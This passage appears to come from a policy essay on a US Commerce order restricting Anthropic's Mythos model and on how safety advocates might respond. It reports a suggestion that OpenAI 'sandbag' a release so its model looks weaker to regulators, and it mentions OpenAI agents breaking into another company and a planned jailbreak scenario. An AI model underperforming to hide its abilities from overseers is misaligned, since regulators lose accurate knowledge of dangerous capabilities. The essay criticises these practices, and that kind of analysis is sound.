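Some effective altruists had a different complaint. They argued that the June order made AI more dangerous by slowing the company that cared most about safety. They thought a careful developer needs to be well ahead when AI systems begin to do most AI research, so that it can slow down and make them safe without being overtaken. Mythos, they argued, had put Anthropic ahead and was speeding up its research, and the government helped less careful rivals when it took the model away from many of Anthropic's own researchers.

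The loss of time was probably small. People who make this argument cite estimates that Mythos made Anthropic's research between 1.55 and 4 times as fast. At the lower figure, 18 days without it would have produced about as much as 12 days with it, a loss of about six days. At the higher figure, the loss would have been between 13 and 14 days. Both calculations assume that all staff lost the model and had no substitute. But the order let American employees and green-card holders keep using it, everyone could still use Opus 4.8, and foreign employees regained permission to use Mythos 5 after two weeks.

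Officials also delayed the public launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, so Anthropic was not the only leading company they held back. But Anthropic probably lost more research time, because its foreign researchers could not use its model, while OpenAI's researchers could presumably keep using GPT-5.6 during the delay.

The assumption that Anthropic would use a lead to slow down is harder to test. In a June essay described in *AISN #75*, Anthropic said that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development. It indicated that it would not pause alone, because the least cautious developers might catch up. It later adopted a 14-day wait and postponed a training run. These are real sacrifices, but they add up to far less delay than the year or two that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk.

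A careful company's lead can also make everyone else hurry. The Center for AI Safety observes that companies are racing to automate research while recognising that they might lose control of the results. Anthropic built limits into Fable 5 so that it would not help people develop frontier models, citing concern about faster AI development. Critics suspected the company of wanting to hold back competitors. Anthropic first planned to hide from users when these limits took effect, but changed its mind after complaints. Advocates who think it is too early for anyone to build such systems have little reason to want any company in the lead.

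The argument is therefore a weak criticism of an 18-day order. It would be stronger against a permanent ban on foreign researchers, but such a ban would hurt every leading American laboratory. Yo Shavit of OpenAI warned in June that colleagues on visas might lose access to internal models within a couple of months. Some of them might then take their skills to laboratories abroad.

### Whether the warnings backfired

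Gyges (2026) argues in *Did Anthropic Ask For This?* that Anthropic directly asked for what happened, because two days earlier Amodei had called for a power to block unsafe models. Many people online made the same point more bluntly.

Amodei's own text is the best reply to the critics, because he had asked for independent tests and protection against favouritism, not for an order based on an investor's report. In its statement on the night of the order, Anthropic repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law. Ball answered that regulation can take many forms and the administration had chosen a very bad one. Mowshowitz compares the critics to people who hear someone complain that their house is cold, then tell them not to object when it burns down. Even Thierer, who thinks Anthropic had invited far-reaching controls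 for years, urged people to judge the order on its merits.

The warnings may have helped cause the order. When Sacks defended the order, he reminded readers that Anthropic had promoted Mythos as a cyberweapon that needed regulation. But officials soon held back OpenAI's GPT-5.6 as well, so the warnings were probably not the main reason they acted, though they probably made officials quicker to believe Amazon.

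In an article for CEPA, James Lewis accepts that AI creates real cybersecurity risks but thinks Anthropic and others exaggerated them, perhaps for publicity. He blames fear in the media for panicky decisions like the June order and expects more false alarms. He would rather the government require companies to use AI to make their software safer.

That is a sensible proposal, and advocates who overstate a danger make false alarms more likely. But Lewis goes too far when he says that this threat, unlike missiles or chemical weapons, has no real-world examples. A Chinese state-backed group had already used Anthropic's programming tool for attacks in 2025, and OpenAI's agents broke into another company a month after the June order.

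Saying less would also be dangerous. Dylan Patel of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis suggested, perhaps jokingly, that OpenAI should "sandbag" its next release, making the model look weaker than it was, to avoid export controls. If companies did that, officials would learn about dangerous abilities later and from worse sources. Advocates outside the companies have no product to lose, so they can keep giving warnings. They can also say how certain they are and which response would make things worse. That will not always work, since Amodei described the response he wanted and got a very different one two days later.

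### If Commerce sends another order

Suppose in March 2027 another American developer releases a strong model and a competitor reports a jailbreak. Officials give the developer two hours to withdraw the model. When the developer hesitates, Commerce sends an is-informed letter covering every foreign national. Advocates would differ in what they asked for and what they refused, depending on which of the four positions they held.

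| Position | What advocates would ask for | What they would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Engage | A meeting between CAISI's testers and the developer that day, and a written list of fixes that would end the order | To endorse the order, or to advise in secret without the right to publish disagreements |
| Back oversight, oppose bad tools | A voluntary withdrawal for a few days, an independent test, public reasons and an expiry date | To support a rule based on nationality, or one that rests only on a competitor's report |
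| Keep distance | A quick court ruling and the release of officials' messages with the competitor | To help choose approved customers or design citizenship checks |
| Press from outside | Public hearings, a law that covers every developer, and talks with China about slowing down | To treat the order, or its removal, as a substitute for limits on development |

Several of these requests are compatible. For example, a group could ask for both an independent test and a court ruling. Advocates would disagree most about what to tell the developer. Those who back oversight might urge it to take the model down while testers work, as Mowshowitz would. Those who distrust the state would urge it to refuse and sue, because giving way would make the next demand easier.

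Advocates would also have to speak before they knew much. In June many security professionals signed the open letter without having read Amazon's paper. The signers could safely have objected at once to measures that were wrong no matter how serious the jailbreak was, such as locking out the foreign engineers who might help repair the model. Advocates would do better to wait a few days for a tester's findings before commenting on the danger itself. If the jailbreak turned out to be universal, those who back oversight should ask Commerce for a stricter order that takes the model offline for Americans too.
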